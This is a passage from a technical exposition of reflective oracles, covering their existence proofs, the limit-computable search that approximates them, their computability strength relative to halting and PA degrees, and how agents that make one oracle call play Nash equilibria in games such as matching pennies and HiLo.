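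Each query has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. For a query about machine T at threshold p, playing 0 gives this player a payoff of p, and playing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that T outputs 1. The player therefore plays 1 if this probability is above p, plays 0 if it is below p, and may mix if the two are equal, as the definition requires of the oracle.

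To calculate the payoff for playing 1, the game has to simulate T's calls to the oracle. It cannot use the main players' own actions as the answers. If it did, a main player for M who switched from 0 to 1 would also change the simulated answer to 1, and M would then output 0. The player's payoff would always be 0 for playing 1 and 1/2 for playing 0, so the player would always play 0, even though the correct answer about M would then be 1. A single action would also give the same answer every time a query was repeated, whereas the oracle answers each call independently.

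The game therefore gives each main player B copy players, who supply independent answers with the same probability of playing 1 as the main player. Each copy player plays against an auxiliary player and receives 1 if they choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player receives 1 if it chooses the same action as the main player and the copy player chooses the other one. This is a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

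Suppose the main player plays 1 with probability q and the copy player plays 1 with probability r. The auxiliary player expects (1 − q)r from playing 0 and q(1 − r) from playing 1. Suppose first that q is strictly between 0 and 1. If the auxiliary player always played 0, the copy player would do the same, and the auxiliary player would then do better by playing 1. The reverse happens if the auxiliary player always plays 1. So the auxiliary player must mix, which is possible in equilibrium only if the two expected payoffs are equal:

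(1 − q)r = q(1 − r), so r = q.

If q is 0, any positive r would make the auxiliary player always play 0. The copy player would then also always play 0, so r must be 0. By the same reasoning, r must be 1 when q is 1.

For M alone, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. The main player receives 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it receives 1 if the copy player plays 0 and 0 if the copy player plays 1. In equilibrium, both play 1 with probability 1/2. The machine V, which queries itself twice, needs five players, and the queries about M1 and M2 need six.

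This version also provides a way to find the answers, since any method for finding Nash equilibria works. But it does not cover machines that can make unlimited calls, such as L, which can repeat the same query forever, and it cannot produce an oracle for all machines at once. The general proof covers both cases, although it does not show how to find the fixed point. Leike and colleagues later gave a constructive proof.

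### The earlier probabilistic logic

Two earlier constructions use the same fixed-point theorem. In March 2013, MIRI announced a draft paper on one of them, a probabilistic logic by Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky recalls that Christiano brought the idea to a workshop, where the group spent a week proving that one version after another could not work. They found a promising version the day after the workshop was supposed to end.

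The logic has a function P that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that P must be coherent. This means that the possible worlds in which the theory's axioms hold can be weighted so that each sentence's probability is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. The original aim was for P to describe itself exactly. For any rational numbers a and b, P(φ) would lie between a and b if and only if P assigned probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies between a and b".

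No coherent P can meet this requirement. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then G is true and P must assign it probability 1, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 1", so by the "if" part P(G) is less than 1.

The authors kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

P can then describe its own probabilities to any accuracy but not exactly. This allows a consistent answer to the 30% sentence, just as freedom at the threshold allows consistent answers from a reflective oracle. The proof that a suitable P exists maps each coherent P to the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of this kind about P. Kakutani's theorem gives a P that belongs to its own set.

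P satisfies this principle but cannot be certain that it does, since a contradiction would follow. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, which came out of an attempt to build a logic for reasoning about reflective oracles, shows that P cannot give even a small positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle. The 2013 proof did not show how to compute P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later constructed such a distribution that a program can approximate, with guesses that converge to the right values.

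The principle is also too weak to guarantee good decisions. A comment on Yudkowsky's post describes an agent choosing between action B, which has a payoff of 5, and action A, which has a payoff of 10 unless a sentence G is true. G has probability 0.1, so A should be worth 9. But if P is certain that the agent will choose B, the principle barely constrains what P implies about the case where the agent chooses A. P may make G more likely than not in that case, so A appears to be worth less than 5 and the agent chooses B.

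### Fallenstein's truth predicate

Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates*, published in November 2014, replaces P with a function θ that takes two sentences of set theory, φ and ψ, which may also contain θ. The value of θ(φ, ψ) is 0 if φ is true, 1 if ψ is true, and anything from 0 to 1 if neither is true.

The guarantee applies to a pair of sentences only if no θ makes both true and each is "open", meaning that if it is true for some θ, it remains true after any sufficiently small change to θ's values. The sentence "θ(φ, ψ) is above 1/2" is open, but "θ(φ, ψ) is exactly 1/2" is not. The counterpart of the contrary machine M is the pair where φ is "θ(φ, ψ) is above 1/2" and ψ is "θ(φ, ψ) is below 1/2". The only consistent value is 1/2, which makes both sentences false.

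The truth of an ordinary sentence of set theory does not depend on θ, so such a sentence and its negation always form a valid pair. Therefore θ gives the exact truth value of every ordinary sentence, while a reflective oracle answers questions only about the outputs of machines. Fallenstein's existence proof also assumes that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. The proof for reflective oracles does not need this assumption.

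Unlike P, θ does not have to follow the laws of probability when neither sentence is true. For example, θ(φ, ψ) and θ(ψ, φ) can both be 1. But θ is better suited to making decisions. An agent can let φ state that one action has higher expected utility and ψ state that the other does, then act on the answer. If one action is better, the agent takes it with certainty.

Christiano proposed the switch to machines so that computer scientists could follow the idea more easily. He had discussed a similar oracle with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked on it with Taylor that April. Given a machine M and a number n, that oracle would return a value within 1/n of the interval from P(M outputs 1) to 1 − P(M outputs 0).

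For machines, the two conditions in the definition of a reflective oracle are always open, so there is no need to check each question. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above p, the probability that it does so within some finite number of steps is also above p. It can call the oracle only finitely many times in those steps, so a small enough change to the oracle's answers leaves the probability above p. The same argument applies to outputting 0 with probability above 1 − p. The simpler condition that a machine outputs 1 with probability below p may not be open. For example, the machine L outputs 1 with probability 0 if the oracle always answers 1 to its query, but with probability 1 if the oracle has any chance of answering 0.

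## A search that approximates a reflective oracle, and how powerful the oracle is

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find its answers, and no program can compute them. Suppose a program could estimate, to within 1/3, the oracle's probability of answering 1 to any query. Then a machine T could run this program on the query O(T, 1/2), output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and output 1 otherwise. T always gives the same output, so the oracle must answer the query with that output with probability 1. If the answer is 1, the estimate is at least 2/3 and T outputs 0. If the answer is 0, the estimate is at most 1/3 and T outputs 1. Both cases contradict the requirement that the answer match T's output.

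A program can still approximate some reflective oracles. Leike and colleagues describe a search whose guesses converge to an oracle's answer probabilities, although there is no general way to tell when a guess is close. Functions that a program can approximate this way are called limit-computable.

### Partial oracles

Every query consists of a machine, an input and a fraction, so a program can list all the queries as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. A k-partial oracle assigns an answer probability to each of the first k queries, using only multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. There are three 1-partial oracles, because q₁ can get 0, 1/2 or 1. (Both papers on the search give the number as two, but the exact number doesn't matter.) There are 25 oracles at k = 2 and more than 10³⁰ at k = 10.

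A partial oracle cannot answer every query, so the search runs each machine T under three restrictions:

- If T has not finished after k steps, it stops without output.
- If T submits a query that is not among the first k, it stops without output.
- If T submits one of the first k queries, and the partial oracle gives that query the value v, T receives 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ. (Negative numbers count as 0.) Otherwise it stops without output.

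The amount 2⁻ᵏ is a safety margin. If a full oracle's answer probabilities are all within 2⁻ᵏ of the partial oracle's values, then T is at least as likely to output 1 with the full oracle as under the restrictions, and the same is true of 0.

A k-partial oracle is partially reflective if it meets the two conditions in the definition of a reflective oracle for the first k queries, with the output probabilities taken from these restricted runs. Because no run lasts longer than k steps, a program can check this in finite time by going through every possible sequence of coin flips and replies and adding up the probabilities.

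A (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial oracle if each of the first k values differs by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ between the two. Each old value therefore stays the same or moves one step up or down on the finer grid, while the new query can take any value on that grid.

### The search

The search starts with a partially reflective 1-partial oracle, chooses a partially reflective extension, and continues. If there is no such extension, it goes back a level and tries another option.

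Suppose q₁ is the query O(M, 1/2), where M is the machine that reverses the oracle's answer about itself, and suppose M takes five steps. On levels 1 to 4, M runs out of time, so q₁ can have any value. On each level k from 5 onwards, if q₁ has value v, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ. If v is below 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ, M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the check requires v to be 1, which contradicts v being below 1/2. If v is above 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ, the check requires v to be 0, which is also a contradiction. Only 1/2 and its two neighbours on the grid pass. These values are 15/32, 16/32 and 17/32 at level 5, and 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 at level 10.

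If the search gives q₁ the value 1 on levels 1 and 2, the lowest value q₁ can reach by level 5 is 25/32, which fails. The search may try many values for the other queries on levels 3 and 4 before it returns to level 2 and lowers q₁ to 3/4. q₁ can then move to 5/8, 9/16 and finally 17/32, which passes.

The search never exhausts all its options, because a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's probabilities to the nearest grid values gives a partially reflective oracle on every level, and each extends the one before. The search is explicit, but the proof that it works depends on the fixed-point theorem.

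Each level contains finitely many partial oracles, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The search eventually makes its last change on level 1, then on level 2, and so on. After the last change on level k, later guesses for the first k queries stay within 2⁻ᵏ of their values on that level, so the guesses for each query converge.

The limit is a reflective oracle. The conditions in the definition are open, so if T outputs 1 with probability above p when it uses the limit, it also does so when it runs for enough steps with answers close enough to the limit. So on every sufficiently deep level, the restricted runs also give a probability above p, and the check requires the answer 1. The same argument works for the answer 0.

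In general, we cannot tell whether a change on a level is the last one. A branch that will eventually fail can pass many checks first, as the branch with q₁ at 1 did until M had time to finish. No computable formula can even give an upper bound on how long the search takes to reach an accurate guess, because that bound would make the oracle computable.

Wyeth and colleagues adapt the search to the step version of the definition and to machines with more than two possible outputs. They add conditions to the check to ensure that the limit has a single crossover point for each output and that these points add up to 1.

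### How large the safety margin must be

The margin of 2⁻ᵏ comes from the 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues. The 2016 definition uses half that margin, 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Both papers state a lemma that extending a partial oracle never lowers a machine's probability of giving an output, but the lemma fails with the smaller margin.

The table shows a query whose value falls by one grid step at each level, towards a limit of 1/2. The last two columns give the probability that a machine submitting the query receives the answer 1.

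| Level k | Value of the query | Margin 2⁻ᵏ | Margin 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| 4 | 9/16 | 1/2 | 17/32 |

With the smaller margin, a machine that returns this answer becomes less likely to output 1 at each level. Between levels k and k + 1, a value can fall by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, so the margin must shrink by at least that much to compensate. The larger margin shrinks by exactly that much, and the smaller one by only half. The 2016 proof of the lemma uses the larger margin, so it does not match the paper's definition.

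The main theorem holds with either margin, because the proof that the limit is reflective requires the restricted probabilities to converge but not to rise steadily. The lemma justifies discarding failed branches because, with the larger margin, a partial oracle that fails the check has no extension that passes.

### Whether a reflective oracle can decide halting

A reflective oracle's answers about what a program outputs don't necessarily reveal whether the program halts, because the oracle may also answer 1 about a program that runs forever, as in the earlier example of the machine D.

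Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can use this information to decide halting with every reflective oracle. Suppose a machine T could. Given any program x and access to any reflective oracle, T would output 1 with probability above 1/2 if x halts, and 0 with probability above 1/2 if x runs forever. Let O be the limit-computable oracle that the search approximates. Then the query O(T, x, 1/2) would decide without error whether x halts.

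A machine that can decide halting can tell when the search's guesses have settled. For a given query and stage s, a program can look for a later guess more than 1/3 away from the guess at stage s, and halt if it finds one. If this program never halts, the guess at stage s is within 1/3 of the true probability. Since the guesses converge, trying s = 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually reaches such a stage. A machine T′ that can decide halting could therefore calculate the oracle's answer probability for the query O(T′, 1/2) to within 1/3 and output whatever makes the answer wrong. This is the same contradiction that rules out a computable reflective oracle.

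M does not produce this contradiction because it reverses a random answer, so its output is still random. T′ calculates the probability of that answer instead, which makes its output deterministic.

The published statement requires only that T output 1 with probability below 1/2 when x runs forever. A machine that runs x and outputs 1 if x halts would satisfy this. The proof needs the stronger condition that T output 0 with probability above 1/2 when x runs forever.

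### Reflective oracles that encode the halting problem

The proof shows that no limit-computable reflective oracle lets a machine decide halting, but some other reflective oracles do. The definition allows any answer about N, the machine that runs forever on every input. We can therefore fix O(N, x, 1/2) at 1 if program x halts and at 0 if it does not. By the extension theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues, some oracle gives these answers and is correct on all other queries. A machine with access to this oracle can decide whether x halts with one query about N.

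The same method can store any infinite list of yes-or-no answers, including the solution to the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle. Wyeth and colleagues observe that for any probability distribution over sequences, some machine can compute that distribution with a suitable reflective oracle. No single oracle works for every distribution, because there are only countably many machines.

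The definition therefore does not determine how powerful a reflective oracle is. It does set a minimum.

### Consistent guessing and PA degrees

Every reflective oracle can solve what Scott Aaronson named the consistent guessing problem. The input is a program that may output 0, output 1 or run forever. The task is to return 0 or 1 in every case, and to match the program's output if there is one. To solve it for a program T, a machine submits the query O(T, 1/2). If T outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must give the same answer. If T runs forever, either answer is acceptable.

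The oracle may randomise its answer about a program that runs forever, so two calls can give different guesses. Kusum deals with a similar problem by storing each numerical estimate and returning it whenever the request is repeated. A machine that stores its guesses this way stays consistent within a run, but its guesses may differ between runs.

No ordinary program can solve the problem, because it would guess wrong about a second program that computes the first one's guess about it and outputs the opposite. A program with a halting oracle can solve the problem by checking whether the given program halts, running it if it does, and guessing 0 if it does not.

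Logicians compare such problems by their Turing degree. Two problems have the same degree if a machine with an oracle for either one can solve the other. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* defines a class of oracles, called PA, that can extend any partial program with outputs 0 and 1 to one that always answers, which is the consistent guessing problem. The degrees of these oracles are the PA degrees. Every oracle that can decide halting is in PA, but some oracles in PA cannot decide halting, so consistent guessing is easier than the halting problem.

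PA stands for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Some sentences can't be proved or refuted from these axioms, and a completion extends the axioms to settle every sentence without contradiction. A consistent guesser can build a completion by going through the sentences in order. For each sentence φ, it guesses the output of a program that looks for contradictions between the choices made so far and either φ or its negation. The program outputs 0 if it finds a contradiction from φ first and 1 if it finds one from the negation first. The guesser adds φ if the guess is 1 and the negation if it is 0. If only one choice is safe, the program eventually finds the contradiction in the other, so the guess must be right. If both are safe, the program runs forever and either guess works.

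A guesser can also follow an infinite path through a tree. At each fork, it guesses the output of a program that explores both sides and, if one ends, reports the other. *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015) defines a PA degree by this ability. An oracle of such a degree can compute a path through every computable infinite binary tree.

The partial oracles form a tree of this kind once we break each choice into yes-or-no decisions, so a consistent guesser can find an infinite path without backtracking and use it to compute the answer probabilities of a reflective oracle. Conversely, anything that can compute those probabilities can guess consistently by estimating O(T, 1/2) to within 1/3 and rounding. So computing some reflective oracle is exactly as hard as consistent guessing.

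The freedom to give any answer about a program that never halts is enough to create the gap between reflective oracles and halting oracles. Leike and colleagues attribute the gap to randomisation, which they say removes enough information, but consistent guessers need not randomise, and some still cannot decide halting.

A theorem in *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) extends the result about halting to other problems. If no program can solve a yes-or-no problem X, then every computable infinite binary tree has a path that does not help to solve X. Applied to partial oracles, the theorem implies that some reflective oracle cannot be used to solve X. Every reflective oracle contains uncomputable information, but there is no uncomputable yes-or-no problem that all of them can solve.

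### Reflective oracles below the halting problem

The search shows that a machine with a halting oracle can compute some reflective oracle, but a weaker oracle is enough. An oracle A is low if a machine with an ordinary halting oracle can solve A′, the halting problem for machines with access to A. A low oracle cannot decide halting, because A′ would then be at least as hard as the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle, which no such machine can solve.

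*Computability for the absolute Galois group of Q* (2023) states Jockusch and Soare's low basis theorem in the form that applies here: every computable infinite tree with finite computable branching has a path of low degree. Computable branching means that a program can find the number of branches at each node.

To apply the theorem, let each node at level k be a sequence of k partially reflective oracles, each extending the one before. A program can check whether a sequence qualifies, and a node has at most 3ᵏ(2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1) possible successors, so the program can test them all and count those that pass. The tree is infinite because a reflective oracle exists, so by the theorem it has a low path. The limit of that path is a reflective oracle. The kth entry on the path gives the answer probabilities for the first k queries to within 2⁻ᵏ, so a program with access to the low path can compute this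 oracle to any accuracy.

Finite branching alone would not be enough. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) describes a computable tree in which every node has at most two successors, but whose only infinite path can be used to decide which programs halt. One can build such a tree by having the path record, for each program, either the step at which it halts or that it never halts. No program can count the successors of every node in this tree, because there is no computable limit on how long a program may run before it halts.

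The proof of the low basis theorem trims the tree one program at a time. Each step takes a program that uses a path as its oracle and checks whether the part of the tree where the program has not yet halted is infinite. If it is infinite, the step keeps only that part, so the program never halts on any remaining path. If it is finite, the step leaves the tree unchanged, because the program halts on every infinite path in it. A halting oracle can make each decision, since a tree is finite if and only if a search for an empty level halts. The decisions show which programs halt when they use the final path, so the path is low.

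The word "low" describes the path, because a reflective oracle has no Turing degree of its own. Suppose a machine could use O to solve some yes-or-no problem A, and could also compute O's answer probabilities from the solution to A. It could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite, as T′ did with the halting problem. So any yes-or-no problem whose solution is enough to compute the oracle contains more information than a machine can get by querying the oracle.

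### An oracle for short-running machines

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes a variant that a program can compute exactly, but which is reliable only about machines that finish quickly.

Adding a time limit to each query does not make the oracle computable, because machines can use the oracle to extend their own limits. Suppose each query includes a number n, and the oracle must be right about whatever the machine outputs within a time limit that depends on n, such as n² steps. Let B be a program that may run for a very long time. A machine C with input n simulates B for n steps and returns B's output if there is one. Otherwise it queries the oracle about C with input 2ⁿ and returns the answer. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only n + 1 digits, so each version of C finishes within its own limit. Each version also simulates B for exponentially more steps than the one before, so if B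 halts, some version simulates it to the end. The oracle would then solve the consistent guessing problem, so no program could compute the oracle.

The solution is to fix a limit f(n) at the first call. Every later machine in the chain must keep its running time and query length within that limit. Only finitely many queries are this short, so consistent answers should exist for the same reason as in the finite game. If a machine breaks the limit, the oracle may answer anything.

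The post sketches how machines can use such an oracle for two tasks. The first is running a long computation that needs little memory. Each machine in a chain carries out a few steps, writes the intermediate state into a query about the next machine, and returns the answer. The second is deciding whether any string of r bits makes a program accept. A machine that tries a random r-bit string accepts with probability at least 2⁻ʳ if a suitable string exists and with probability 0 if none does, so one query with a threshold between these values is enough to decide. The threshold cannot be 0, because the oracle could then answer 1 even if no suitable string existed.

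These results are tentative. According to the post, they came from about two hours' work. Commenters found the proof of the first result unclear and the proof that the oracles exist not yet rigorous. There is also no upper bound on what such an oracle can do.

The oracle's guarantees also cover much less. Two machines that stay within the same limit can still predict each other, but the oracle may be wrong about any machine that needs more time. Each query has a limited length and must include the threshold, so repeated halving can find a probability only to limited accuracy. A predictor that considers every computable explanation is no longer possible. The post suggests that the variant could instead support a reflective version of AIXItl, an idealised learning agent that considers only programs within fixed limits on length and running time.

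## Matching pennies between two machines that know each other's code

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic machines that can use each other's code to predict each other correctly. If player 1 were going to play heads, player 2 would play tails, so player 1 would switch to tails, and player 2 would then switch to heads. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly.

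Fallenstein and colleagues use this game to illustrate Binmore's claim that a machine cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game. They solve this with an agent that makes its whole decision in one call to a reflective oracle.

### An agent that makes one oracle call

The agent is a program A that outputs 0 or 1, its two possible actions. We model its world as a program W that simulates everything, including A, and returns the outcome. A utility function u gives each outcome a rational number between 0 and 1. To compare its actions, the agent also needs a program W(a), which simulates the same world but replaces A's output with action a. We write U(a) for the expected utility of the outcome of W(a).

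Running W(0) and W(1) many times to estimate U(0) and U(1) would bring back the endless loop of simulations if the world contained another agent that did the same. The agent therefore uses a machine E, which runs W(1) and W(0) once each and then returns 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

and otherwise returns 0. The two utilities differ by at most 1, so this number is always between 0 and 1. The agent never runs E. It submits the query O(E, 1/2) and takes the answer as its action.

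For example, suppose action 0 earns the agent $20 and action 1 earns $15, and utility is the amount earned divided by $20. E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent earns $20.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agent maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle meets the definition on this one query. Averaged over everything random in the two runs, E returns 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2, which leaves three cases:

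- If U(1) is greater than U(0), E returns 1 with probability above 1/2. The definition requires the oracle to answer 1 every time, and maximising utility requires the agent to play 1 every time.
- If U(1) is less than U(0), E returns 1 with probability below 1/2. The oracle must always answer 0, and the agent must always play 0.
- If U(1) equals U(0), E returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may give any answer, and the agent may take either action.

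The agent plays whatever the oracle answers, so the oracle and the agent must meet the same requirement in every case.

The one-call agent always moves, even when both actions have the same value. Wyeth and colleagues point out that calculating each action's value with the oracle and choosing the larger fails in this case. No machine can recognise every exact tie, so an agent that refined its estimates until one action came out ahead might never move. With more than two actions, the one-call agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the next, and so on, which takes k − 1 calls for k actions.

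### Causal decision theory

Fallenstein and colleagues assume the agent follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. They imagine the agent as a robot in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The robot works out what would happen if someone replaced the signal leaving its decision-making component with a 0 or a 1. Everything else runs as before, including any other agent, even one with identical code.

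The main alternative is evidential decision theory. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, an evidential agent chooses the action it would most like to learn it had taken. When it faces a copy of itself, it treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's. The two theories lead to different choices in the prisoner's dilemma, for example.

The theory also assumes that the agent already has the program W(a), which only has to reproduce the real world when a is the action the agent actually takes. If the agent always plays 0, W(1) does not have to match the real world. The theorem therefore guarantees the best choice according to W(a), but not that W(a) is right about the action the agent never takes.

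### Why both players toss a fair coin

Now suppose two of these agents, A1 and A2, play matching pennies. Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let the winner receive a utility of 1 and the loser 0. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that A1 and A2 play heads.

Player 1 expects a payoff of s₂ from heads and 1 − s₂ from tails, so player 1's machine E1 returns 1 with probability (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2, which is s₂. Player 2 expects 1 − s₁ from heads and s₁ from tails, so E2 returns 1 with probability 1 − s₁.

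We have already solved these equations for the machines M1 and M2, where M1 repeats the oracle's answer about M2 and M2 reverses the oracle's answer about M1. The only solution is 1/2 for both players, so each tosses a fair coin.

The code of these agents is circular. A1 contains the code of E1, which simulates a world containing A2. A2 contains the code of E2, which simulates a world containing A1. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that such programs exist. Running them does not cause an infinite regress, because an agent inside a simulation makes one oracle call and stops.

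This only partly answers Binmore's objection. Each agent can play the game and still predict the other's probability of playing heads, but it cannot predict the other's actual move, which is the kind of prediction Binmore had in mind.

Philosophers had already used causal decision theory to justify mixed strategies. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their result with a condition called self-ratification, discussed by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action ratifies itself if it is still the best choice given the evidence that the agent is taking it. Against an accurate predictor, playing heads is evidence that the opponent will play tails, so the agent would rather have played tails. Tails fails in the same way, but tossing a coin ratifies itself. The definition of a reflective oracle imposes a similar condition on all the players at once.

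### A lopsided version

In matching pennies, the agents and the machines they ask about all output 1 with probability 1/2. These probabilities are no longer all equal if matching on 1 is worth more than matching on 0. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first, and the two payoffs always add up to 1.

| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

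Player 1 expects s₂ from playing 1 and (1 − s₂)/2 from playing 0. Player 2 expects 1 − s₁ from playing 1 and s₁ + (1 − s₁)/2 from playing 0. Putting these values into the formula for E gives

P(E1 returns 1) = (3s₂ + 1)/4 and P(E2 returns 1) = (3 − 3s₁)/4.

If s₂ is above 1/3, E1 returns 1 with probability above 1/2, so s₁ must be 1. E2 then never returns 1, so s₂ must be 0, a contradiction. If s₂ is below 1/3, s₁ must be 0. E2 then returns 1 with probability 3/4, so s₂ must be 1, also a contradiction. So s₂ is 1/3. Since player 2 randomises, E2 must return 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which makes s₁ equal to 1/3.

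Each agent plays 1 with probability 1/3, although each queried machine returns 1 with probability 1/2. E1's output compares player 1's actions, and a probability of 1/2 means they are equally good. To predict player 1's move, a machine should query A1 instead of E1.

Player 1 receives 1/3 on average from either action, and so from any mixture of them. s₁ depends on player 2's payoffs because it makes player 2's actions equally good. If player 1 received 1/4 for matching on 0 and player 2's payoffs stayed the same, s₂ would fall to 1/5 but s₁ would still be 1/3.

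The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that a player who is indifferent between two actions can do no better or worse by changing the mixture, which raises the question of why player 1 would settle on exactly 1/3. The one-call agent plays the oracle's answer rather than choosing a mixture, and no other probability would be consistent. If s₁ were 0.4, E2 would return 1 with probability 0.45, so player 2 would always play 0. E1 would then return 1 with probability 1/4, so the oracle would have to answer 0 for player 1 every time, which contradicts s₁ = 0.4.

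### The equivalence with Nash equilibrium

The same reasoning works for any number of players. Let F be a program that takes the actions of n agents and returns an outcome. The world W runs F on the outputs of A₁ to Aₙ. For player i, W(a) replaces only that player's action with a. Fallenstein and colleagues consider the game in which player i's payoff for a list of actions is the expected utility of F's outcome. Let sᵢ be the probability that Aᵢ plays 1. They prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the definition on the n queries O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

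In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected payoff, given the other players' probabilities. With two actions, this means sᵢ is 1 if playing 1 is better, 0 if playing 0 is better, and anything from 0 to 1 if the two actions are equally good. sᵢ is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 about Eᵢ, and we have shown that the definition imposes the same three conditions on it. The equivalence follows by applying the argument for one agent to each player.

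The proof relies on the oracle randomising independently on each call. A Nash equilibrium requires each player to randomise separately, so that the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the players' probabilities. If the oracle gave several players the same random answer, it could coordinate their actions, as a traffic light does by showing red to one driver and green to another. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

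Every reflective oracle therefore gives a Nash equilibrium of the game. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. To prove this, let F return the list of actions, and take any equilibrium s₁, …, sₙ. For each player i, set the probability that the oracle answers 1 to O(Eᵢ, 1/2) to sᵢ. By the extension theorem, some oracle has these probabilities and is correct on all other queries. The agents then play the chosen equilibrium, so by the equivalence the oracle is also correct on the n queries we fixed.

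This argument requires that F not call the oracle. If it did, completing the oracle could change the payoffs, and the chosen probabilities might no longer be an equilibrium. The argument allows irrational equilibrium probabilities, which sometimes occur with three or more players, because the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, even though thresholds must be rational.

The equivalence also depends on causal decision theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes learning agents that share a reflective oracle but treat their own actions as evidence about the other players. They converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each player uses the best strategy given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. This need not be a Nash equilibrium.

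### Opponents as ordinary parts of the world

Fallenstein and colleagues define agents that do not need the explicit list of players that a textbook game provides. When E1 simulates the world, it runs A2 like any other part of the program, without using player 2's utility function or assuming that player 2 is rational.

Suppose we replace player 2 with a simple device that plays heads with probability 0.4. A1 still queries the oracle about a machine that simulates the world. That machine now returns 1 with probability 0.4, so A1 always plays tails and wins 60% of the time.

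The world program can also represent the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, by selecting a hypothesis with the probability the agent gives it and then simulating that hypothesis. Suppose player 1 believes there is a 20% chance that its opponent is a device that always plays heads and an 80% chance that it is A2, and A2 knows that it faces A1. E1 then returns 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.8s₂, while E2 still returns 1 with probability 1 − s₁. In the only consistent solution, player 1 plays heads with probability 0.5 and A2 with probability 0.375. A2's lower probability offsets the device, so the overall chance that player 1 faces heads is still 1/2.

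The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, had already treated opponents as part of an uncertain world. He held that rationality in games is no different from rationality elsewhere, because other people's acts are facts about the world, as natural disasters are. The oracle gives a machine a way to work out these facts when they include the behaviour of equally powerful machines.

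Each agent still treats itself differently from everything else, because W(a) has to mark where in the world the agent's own action enters.

### How the oracle selects an equilibrium

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a coordination game called HiLo, in which two players get a high payoff if both choose one action, a lower payoff if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. Let the payoffs be 1 if both play 1 and 1/2 if both play 0.

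Player 1 has the same payoffs here as in the lopsided game, so E1 again returns 1 with probability (3s₂ + 1)/4. Player 2 now has the same payoffs as player 1, so E2 returns 1 with probability (3s₁ + 1)/4. If s₂ is above 1/3, s₁ must be 1, and then s₂ must be 1. If s₂ is below 1/3, both must be 0. If s₂ is exactly 1/3, s₁ must also be 1/3.

| Each agent plays 1 with probability | E1 and E2 each return 1 with probability | Expected payoff for each player |
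|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each row comes from some reflective oracle, and the agents' code is the same in all three. With an oracle that always answers 0 to both queries, the agents always receive 1/2, although both would prefer 1. Each makes the best choice given what the other does, and neither can change the oracle. The mixed equilibrium is worse because the agents fail to match 4/9 of the time.

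An oracle does not have to follow a general rule for choosing equilibria. If we add a useless instruction to the code of both agents and their machines, the queries change, and the oracle can answer the new ones differently. By the extension theorem, a single reflective oracle can make the original agents always play 1 and the modified agents always play 0 in the same game.

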